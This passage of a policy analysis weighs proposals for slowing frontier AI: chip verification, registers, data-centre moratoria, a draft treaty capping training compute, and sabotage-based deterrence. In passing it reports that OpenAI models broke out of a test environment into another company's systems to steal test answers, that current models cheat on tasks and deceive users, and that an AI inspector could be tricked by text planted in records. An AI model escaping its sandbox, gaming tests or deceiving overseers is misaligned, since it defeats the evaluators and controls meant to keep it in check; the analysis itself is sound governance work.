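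Inspectors enforcing a limit on training have to know what the chips have been doing. They could read a developer's code and records, but few companies would show these to a rival state. Verification researchers are looking for ways to answer one agreed question, such as whether a data centre has used more than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing anything else. Fist and colleagues describe four approaches.

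- **Secure reporting.** The chip produces a signed statement about the code it is running. Some Nvidia chips already do a limited version of this.
- **Spot checks.** Inspectors rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results.
- **Power meters.** Instruments outside the chips measure electricity use, from which inspectors infer the type of work.
- **AI inspectors.** An AI system that both sides trust examines the secret records, reports only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory. A developer might trick it with misleading text planted in the records.

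In a spot check, the developer logs a training run in thousands of segments and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log, so it can't change the log later without being detected. A machine inside the data centre then reruns randomly chosen segments and reports only whether the results match the log. If the developer has falsified 300 segments and the machine reruns 1 per cent of all segments, the chance of catching at least one falsified segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. With ten falsified segments, it is about 10 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing large-scale cheating, but only on chips that inspectors know about, so they depend on the register. Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres with satellites, infrared sensors and supply-chain records.

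Fist and colleagues judge that no verification technology is mature, that most of the promising ones are not yet working prototypes, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on them, even by an optimistic count. Barnett agrees that the technology must advance beyond demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. Rivals would have a strong incentive to break it, so Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating.

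Without such technology, a state that wants certainty can resort to the much cruder option of demanding that its rival disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would end ordinary uses of AI along with dangerous training. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. For the proportionality test, the milder measure is available only if somebody develops it in advance.

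### Measures worth taking even if the danger proves small

Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They therefore set five criteria for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret:

1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. Impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
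4. Avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories and countries.
5. Avoid creating regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Research on verification does well on the first four criteria. It restricts nobody, and if it succeeds, people can keep using existing models while a limit on training is in force. Cautious developers gain most, because they could slow down without trusting their rivals. It is also cheap. A good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, while Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than $1 billion a day. It is less certain to meet the fifth criterion, because the proposed research consortium would include the AI companies whose compliance its technology is supposed to check.

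A chip register does nearly as well. It would list a hospital's chips as well as a frontier developer's, so it is not well targeted, but registration is a small burden. The register would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, because it would help officials enforce export controls. People who think those controls are a mistake will see this as a drawback.

Location checks are harder to judge because much depends on their design. Fist and colleagues argue that these checks could speed up the spread of AI by making the US government more willing to allow chip sales to friendly countries. This is plausible where smuggling is the main worry, but the checks would not resolve concerns about a Malaysian data centre whose chips stay in place while Chinese customers use them. Barnett would go further by requiring a chip to prove its location to function. Whoever runs that system could shut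 down other people's computers, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth criterion. A chip that reports its location but keeps working if the check fails would provide much of the same information with less risk.

Other measures described as preparation are already restrictions. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, which would keep chips in a few large, easily monitored data centres. Universities and small companies could still rent compute but would lose the choice of owning it, and the five companies that already hold most of the world's AI compute would gain customers. This fails the fifth criterion and probably the second. Both papers also recommend tighter controls on chipmaking machines, which would burden buyers of those machines whether or not AI ever became dangerous.

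### Whether the machinery would be misused

The main objection to all these tools is that governments rarely leave such tools unused. Calls to prepare did turn quickly into calls to act. A week after the employees' statement, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to slow American developers. Amodei had asked for the option to slow down, but by mid-September he was urging its use, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, though Amodei still rejected a pause.

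But the tools did not exist yet, so they cannot have caused this change. Amodei gives two other reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Using an option because the evidence has changed is using it as intended. The more serious worry is that a government that can already count every chip will find a cap easier to impose, whether the cap is justified or merely popular.

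In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration stretched export controls beyond their usual purpose to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these restrictions as having "few rules or transparency". Opponents of new machinery for slowing AI can cite this as evidence that powers expand, and supporters can cite it as evidence of what happens without preparation. Mowshowitz predicts "much worse mechanisms" if governments have to coordinate in a hurry. Fist and colleagues fear that public anger will produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

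The supporters' argument is stronger when it comes to information. The US government could already stop a company from releasing a model, with or without a chip register. It lacked a settled standard for when to use that power and a good way to check the facts. Registers and verification could supply the facts, but the standard can only come from legislation or published guidelines. The argument is much weaker for chips that officials can switch off, because those would give the government a new power.

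Regulatory capture by the leading companies is a separate danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race whose speed he wants to set. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the word "frontier" a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their support makes it less likely that the plan is just a trick to keep Anthropic ahead, but all three men run large companies that could benefit if smaller ones found the rules too expensive to follow.

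Amodei's position on state laws is some evidence against capture. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company trying to write its own rules would usually prefer a single weak federal law. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September gives more support to the critics. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

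Congress could reduce these risks by funding verification research, publishing the designs so that small developers can use them, restricting the register to stated purposes, and making the location requirement expire unless lawmakers renew it. A later Congress could remove any of these protections. That is a minor problem for research, which gives officials no authority over anyone, but a serious one for a system that can disable chips, because the chips' owners could not easily remove the mechanism once the law had changed.

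## Bans on new data centres and a proposed treaty limit on training

Some proposals would have governments only prepare to slow AI and decide later whether to do so. Others would cap compute now, by stopping the construction of data centres or forbidding large training runs. Construction bans draw support from people who worry about electricity bills as well as people who fear AI. A limit on training needs an international agreement, and its advocates mainly want to prevent superintelligence.

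### A federal ban on construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, that would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres across the country, including projects already under way. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or very densely packed servers. A large weather-forecasting computer could therefore count as an AI data centre even if it never ran an AI model.

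Congress could lift the ban only by passing laws that meet certain conditions. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win the consent of nearby communities. One of the laws would have to end the ban explicitly.

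The bill would also prohibit exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. No country has such laws, so *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes the provision as a temporary blanket ban on all AI chip exports.

In March, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported little support for it. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On 17 November, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for its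 passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it.

### Local pauses and a lawsuit

Local governments have moved faster. Loudoun County in Virginia has more than 250 data centres, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). On 1 September 2026 its board of supervisors postponed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 projects, according to Fitzgerald and Yurrita's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (2026). Cornfield's *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026) reports that in November the supervisors voted to delay approvals for data centres and electrical substations for 12 months. EcoPortal's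 *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026) reports that they want to review the environmental and energy effects. Neighbouring Prince William County took a milder step in September by ending automatic approvals, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their complaint, which relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier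 AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on these claims by 13 November.

The lawsuit is better targeted than the bill because it would stop the work that the plaintiffs think is dangerous without restricting ordinary computing. The executives' warnings make it hard for the defendants to call the danger imaginary, though a warning about future systems doesn't prove that today's research breaks the law. A court order would bind only five companies. Chinese developers are months behind, so an order that stopped only American ones would lose most of its value within a year.

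### One ban for four different worries

Supporters of a moratorium on data centre construction cite at least four concerns: electricity prices, damage to the local environment, lost jobs and the danger of AI itself. A national ban addresses some of these much better than others.

A ban would stop new data centres from pushing up electricity bills, but governments could instead make data centres pay for the power and grid connections they need. The House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider such a rule, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that one Senate Democrat blocked the bill in September because it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative. Until Congress or the states have tried a strict charging rule, it is hard to call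 a ban necessary to protect electricity customers from higher bills.

Water use, noise and air pollution depend on the site, so they justify local rules rather than a uniform national one. Loudoun's residents live with the power lines and elect the people who decide, and the pause lasts only a year. They also bear an economic cost, since data centres helped make Loudoun one of the richest counties in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. A short pause for a review, decided by the people it affects most, seems proportionate.

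The connection between a ban on new data centres and protecting jobs is weaker. A shortage of computing capacity would slow the replacement of workers by making AI more expensive, but existing data centres could still run the models that replace them. Construction workers would lose work immediately. Congress could tax AI companies and share the money without stopping construction.

A construction ban would slow the development of dangerous AI but not stop it. The growth rates used earlier were 4-fold a year for training compute and 10-fold a year for methods. If the ban stopped all growth in training compute and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would keep growing at about 60 per cent of its previous pace (log 10 / log 40). The initial slowdown would be smaller still, because developers could move chips from serving customers to training. A site at the bill's 20-megawatt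 threshold could hold roughly 14,000 H100s, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling. At full rated speed, those chips could perform about 10^26 operations in 100 days, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Many larger sites already exist, and the bill would let their owners keep training on them.

Combining the four worries has a political advantage. Ocasio-Cortez blames the harms of AI on the lack of federal legislation, and a ban would give some of the world's richest companies a strong reason to want such legislation. But the ban would also burden everyone else who needs new computing capacity, and the conditions for lifting it are poorly matched to the danger. The ban would continue if Congress passed a strict safety law but no law on sharing AI's wealth. Construction would resume once Congress met every condition, even though requiring approval before release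 does not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

### Whether building would move abroad

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, the physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin warns that an AI laboratory that found domestic supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". He does not estimate how many would. A construction ban on its own would give laboratories a strong incentive to relocate, because they can ship chips to another country and serve American customers over the internet.

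The bill's export ban would block that route for chips under American control, but it would do great harm. Chipmakers could neither sell AI chips for new or upgraded American data centres nor export them, so Nvidia would lose most of its market. Hospitals and universities in allied countries would lose access to new chips because their governments had not adopted a law like the American one on union jobs and wealth sharing. China could continue building with Huawei's chips. Huawei makes too few to fill the gap soon, but it would face almost no competition for the world's remaining customers.

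If data centres did move abroad, a ban would still achieve its local aims, because Loudoun's air and electricity supply would benefit just as much if a company built in Malaysia instead. But the ban would do little for American workers, whom a model running in Malaysia could replace just as easily, and nothing to prevent loss of control of AI. People who want a moratorium because they fear AI therefore need an agreement that covers other countries.

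### Training limits in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement, written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of its executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits. The draft divides training runs by size.

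| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or permission |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval and may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

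The approval rule applies to quite small projects. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, at a cost of roughly $8,000 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. A Brazilian university planning anything larger would have to submit its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

Within 120 days, states would also have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre, but they could keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. The 16-chip threshold is about 47 times lower than the one in the American export rule of November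 2026. They expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, so the treaty depends on registers, sales records and whistleblowers for the small clusters.

New chips would be easier to track. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to its data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would probably not be able to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council could also limit total production so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

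### How the limits compare with current models

The ban would have covered many models even when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Frontier models that year used roughly 10 to 100 times the limit. Developers publish few figures for 2026, but if training compute has kept quadrupling each year, their largest runs are now about 40 to 400 times the limit.

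Other proposals are much more permissive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators often discuss a first ceiling of 10^25 FLOP and a cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit would have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

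Scher and colleagues set their training limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expected danger "given current algorithms", meaning those of 2025. Algorithms have since had sixteen months to improve. At the 3-fold yearly rate they cite, a run at the limit now achieves what took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, roughly the compute of DeepSeek-R1. At 10-fold, it achieves what took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well within the range of that year's frontier models. To hold models to the capability Scher and colleagues had in mind, negotiators would now have to set the limit between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower figure in about five weeks, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too.

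The draft lets the head of the technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the council must agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This is more reliable than waiting for a test to reveal a specific danger, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under the treaty.

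### Limits on research

A fixed cap would soon fail if researchers kept improving their methods, so the treaty would restrict research as well. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to forbid people to do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed.

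American law has a precedent for secrecy this strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone discovers it, even someone outside government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on teaching machine learning methods would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does, since tens of thousands attend the main AI conferences each year.

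Restrictions on ideas are also much harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview them and track their job changes. But they accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate the research.

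### Inspection and the problem of the veto

Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would be permanently present at declared data centres. They could use power meters and spot checks, or limit the speed of connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not easily train them. If these measures did not give enough assurance of compliance, owners would have to switch the chips off. The verification tools are still immature, so much ordinary AI use might stop at first.

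Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Any state could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council approved the inspection by consensus. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's spy satellites from interference and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A serious suspicion could still end in deadlock between the two, leaving sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force, which a state could use on its own judgement and defend to the council afterwards.

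Smaller states would have little say, because only the council could amend the treaty. States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Many governments would therefore join under pressure, so their consent is weaker evidence that a treaty is milder than an export control.

### What people would lose and keep

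People could keep using existing models, and factories could make more chips to run them. This exemption preserves much more now than it did in 2025, because models have become far more useful and businesses have barely begun to adapt to them. Developers could also update old models within the 10^23 FLOP limit.

The treaty would deny everyone the benefits of better general-purpose models. Koonin's list of benefits includes cancer diagnosis, drug development, crop yields and weather forecasts. Specialised models could still improve in each of these fields, but a model that reasons better would help in all of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, along with harm to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that governments would abuse their new surveillance powers. They think the present course is worse for freedom, because the first superintelligence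 might leave between one and ten people in control.

The exemption for existing models is also less safe than it was. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought running these models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is no longer true, so a state could use permitted models to do forbidden research. Preventing this would require inspectors to monitor how people use AI as well as what they train, which is far more intrusive than the draft is meant to be.

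### The case for a complete halt

Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to manage technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and cannot inspect its internal workings well enough to know what goals it has. Current models still cheat on tasks and deceive users despite their developers' efforts, and if a system able to overpower humanity had the same faults, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

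On this view, each milder course leaves the main danger in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Stronger defences might come too late, since AI could find new weapons faster than people could protect themselves. A short pause might end before anyone had worked out how to give AI safe goals. Some developers hope to have AI solve that problem, but this would require trusting systems whose own goals are in doubt. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep the halt in place, possibly for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of success.

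Scher and colleagues argue convincingly for acting early, because a government that later finds it was too cautious can raise the limit, but it cannot undo an extinction. Their claim that only a halt is acceptable is weaker. They say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, but milder measures might also reduce that chance, and they do not estimate how likely their own treaty is to hold. If it had a one in five chance of lasting long enough, a less ambitious agreement that was more likely to last could prevent more deaths.

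### Koonin's case against such treaties

Koonin argues that any global limit on AI development would fail because it would be too hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium, but a large AI training run uses commercial chips and can resemble weather forecasting from outside. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", and that a bedroom or a bunker can serve as a laboratory.

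Koonin's objection is much too strong for today's largest models. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token of training data), training it on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored would need about 20 months to do this. Renting cloud computing would not avoid monitoring, because the treaty also puts cloud companies' data centres under inspection. Satellites can also spot big sites such as Huawei's at Horinger, although the images don't show what the chips are doing. But Koonin's objection will become stronger as methods improve, and it already applies to the limits on research, which leave inspectors with little to count.

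His second objection is that states keep agreements only while they have little to lose by it. Governments have repeatedly missed their climate targets, and some have violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. AI offers military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. Open societies would comply visibly while closed ones did as they pleased, so the treaty would restrain the wrong countries.

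Scher and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of cheating. A country that burns coal gains while others share the damage, but a country that lost control of a superintelligence would be among its victims. A government that expects to lose control therefore has no reason to cheat, while one that thinks it could control the system has a strong reason to. The treaty therefore needs leaders in both Washington and Beijing to fear losing control, and Trump and Xi's vague agreement in November falls far short of that.

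Koonin also says that arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing it. For most purposes that is a success, but Scher and colleagues need a stricter standard because they think a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe. Even so, a treaty that delayed superintelligence by ten years and then failed would be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

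Finally, Koonin doubts that voters would accept the loss of medical and economic benefits for long. This would be less of a problem at first, because people could keep using existing models. Opposition would grow if people came to believe that better models were safe and that only the treaty kept them away. Koonin would rather strengthen defences and keep the United States at the frontier. But his belief that a lead is worth defending is hard to reconcile with his claim that the methods are public and anyone can buy the chips. A lead can last only if rivals can't easily copy AI, and in that case limits on chips can work.

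### How strong the evidence must be

A simple count of lives gives a rough idea of the evidence needed to justify a treaty. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in 12 million more deaths. To save as many lives, the treaty would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, given a world population of about 8 billion. If better AI would have prevented 10 per cent of deaths, the required reduction would be 1.5 points. A treaty that also added a 1 per cent chance of a war killing a billion people would have to reduce the probability by about a further 0.125 points. The count leaves out wealth and freedom, which favour development, and future generations, which greatly favour caution.

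Because these numbers are small, governments would need only good reason to think that the danger is at least a few per cent and that the treaty would remove a fair share of it, not proof that superintelligence would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These answers are informed guesses about something that has never happened, so they justify serious concern more than they justify any particular figure.

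There is less evidence that the treaty would work. It relies on verification tools that do not exist yet, thresholds that progress has made outdated, and a council on which either of the two states most likely to be suspected of a breach could block an inspection. If the danger is 10 per cent and the treaty has a one in five chance of preventing it, the treaty reduces the danger by 2 percentage points, which justifies the halt even with the high estimate of medical benefits. If the danger is 1 per cent, the treaty reduces it by 0.2 points, and the halt is justified only if better models would have saved few lives. At present the draft fails the proportionality test mainly because it probably could not do what it promises. Working verification and fear of the danger in both the American and Chinese governments would change that judgement more than another survey of experts.

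## Threats to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres

A limit on training needs a way to respond to a state that ignores it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves sabotage and military force as a last resort, but two well-known proposals rely much more on the threat of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky would use it to enforce an agreement among the great powers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to threaten each other without any agreement, and think those threats could keep the peace.

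### Yudkowsky's enforcement proposal

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made his proposal in a *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted governments to agree to shut down the largest chip clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone may use for training, with no exception for armies. They would lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

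The proposal puts a treaty and warnings before any strike, which critics often leave out when they call it a plan to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky restated the idea in April 2026, comparing the use of force to the enforcement of an ordinary law, where people know what is forbidden and who will enforce it, so they can avoid punishment. In his example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, builds an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He wants the warning to be blunt because leaders have started wars by misjudging threats, as Hitler did over Poland in 1939.

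Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would be suicidal. He may be right, but this is a fairly easy case because a small state faces two great powers that already agree. If China or the United States refused to join, the same threat would be an ultimatum to a nuclear superpower. That government would probably reject it, hide its data centres and speed up its research.

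### How mutual sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that states won't wait for a treaty before trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A country that built and controlled it could dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control of it could destroy them, so the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project either way. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens an attacker with retaliation, MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it is finished, so that starting it seems pointless.

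The threats form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against a rival's AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils a project.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this standoff to stay stable by itself. Each side would have to know the escalation ladder, so it didn't mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. States would need to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service, preferably through inspections. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972. They would also have to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. The standoff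 would end with slow, jointly supervised work towards superintelligence.

The authors deny advocating attacks and say they are analysing a situation already forming. But they also advise states to get better at sabotage and to leave their own data centres vulnerable. Even if they are right about the situation, their advice could be bad, because a government that expects dangerous threats can try to make them less likely.

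### Whether a rival could recognise the danger

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to detect. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come faster than an intelligence agency could confirm it. The work is hard to monitor because it is spread across many laboratories, often with several sites each. Finally, spying could provoke the rival, because an agency that can watch a project can often steal from it.

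METR's work at Anthropic supports Arnold's argument. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency assessing a hostile laboratory would have much less information.

Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a bid in any given year. The agency detects 90 per cent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance that a report is correct is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. A government that acted on every report would therefore attack a project that posed no such threat about two times in three.

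Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states might attack on bad evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM, which at least calls for inspections and regular talks. This is true and answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a state can safely threaten sabotage before the inspections exist.

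MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out a circularity. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors the threatening state can't tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to rely on spying at first and verification later. States would therefore be making threats before verification was in place, when mistakes are most likely.

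### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasting this gradual progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable.

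Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". They add that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond.

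The point about vagueness is right, since a rival can fear a response without knowing exactly what would trigger it. But the cyberattack example doesn't solve the problem of gradual change. Everyone would notice a national blackout and know when it began, whereas two honest analysts could disagree about how close a laboratory such as Anthropic is to complete automation. The reply about time is plausible but uncertain, because nobody knows whether the acceleration will compound.

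MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites and sales records make these easier to monitor, but a line there would also block a lot of harmless AI. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a line under threat, so in practice it would need something like the treaty cap.

### Damage that only delays a project

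Sabotage may not be able to stop a determined country. Developers can repair the damage and resume from an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and chips would keep appearing, so deterrence could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently.

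Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND noticed that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. This weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose success is worth *V* and rivals will wreck the project with probability *p*. If they do nothing else to punish the state, continuing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* minus the running costs. Even with *p* at 80 per cent, continuing is still worthwhile unless those costs exceed a fifth of *V*.

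Rivals could add a penalty *K*. Leaving running costs aside, the state will stop only if *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*. When *p* is 80 per cent, the penalty must be worth more than a quarter of the prize. If the state's leaders believe the prize is world dominance, only something close to war would be a large enough penalty. MIRI similarly concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate than disabling a project.

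Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A racing state would have to spend money protecting its work, which would slow its research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would learn how determined it was.

That is a good answer to the claim that MAIM is useless, but a delay can justify much less violence than a permanent solution. At the 40-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, destroying half of a country's AI compute would set it back about ten weeks (log 2 / log 40 of a year), and destroying nine-tenths would set it back about seven and a half months. The delay would be longer if the country couldn't replace its chips, and shorter if it still had enough chips for its most important project. Either way, an attacker would have to hit many sites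 to gain less than a year.

### Retaliation between nuclear powers

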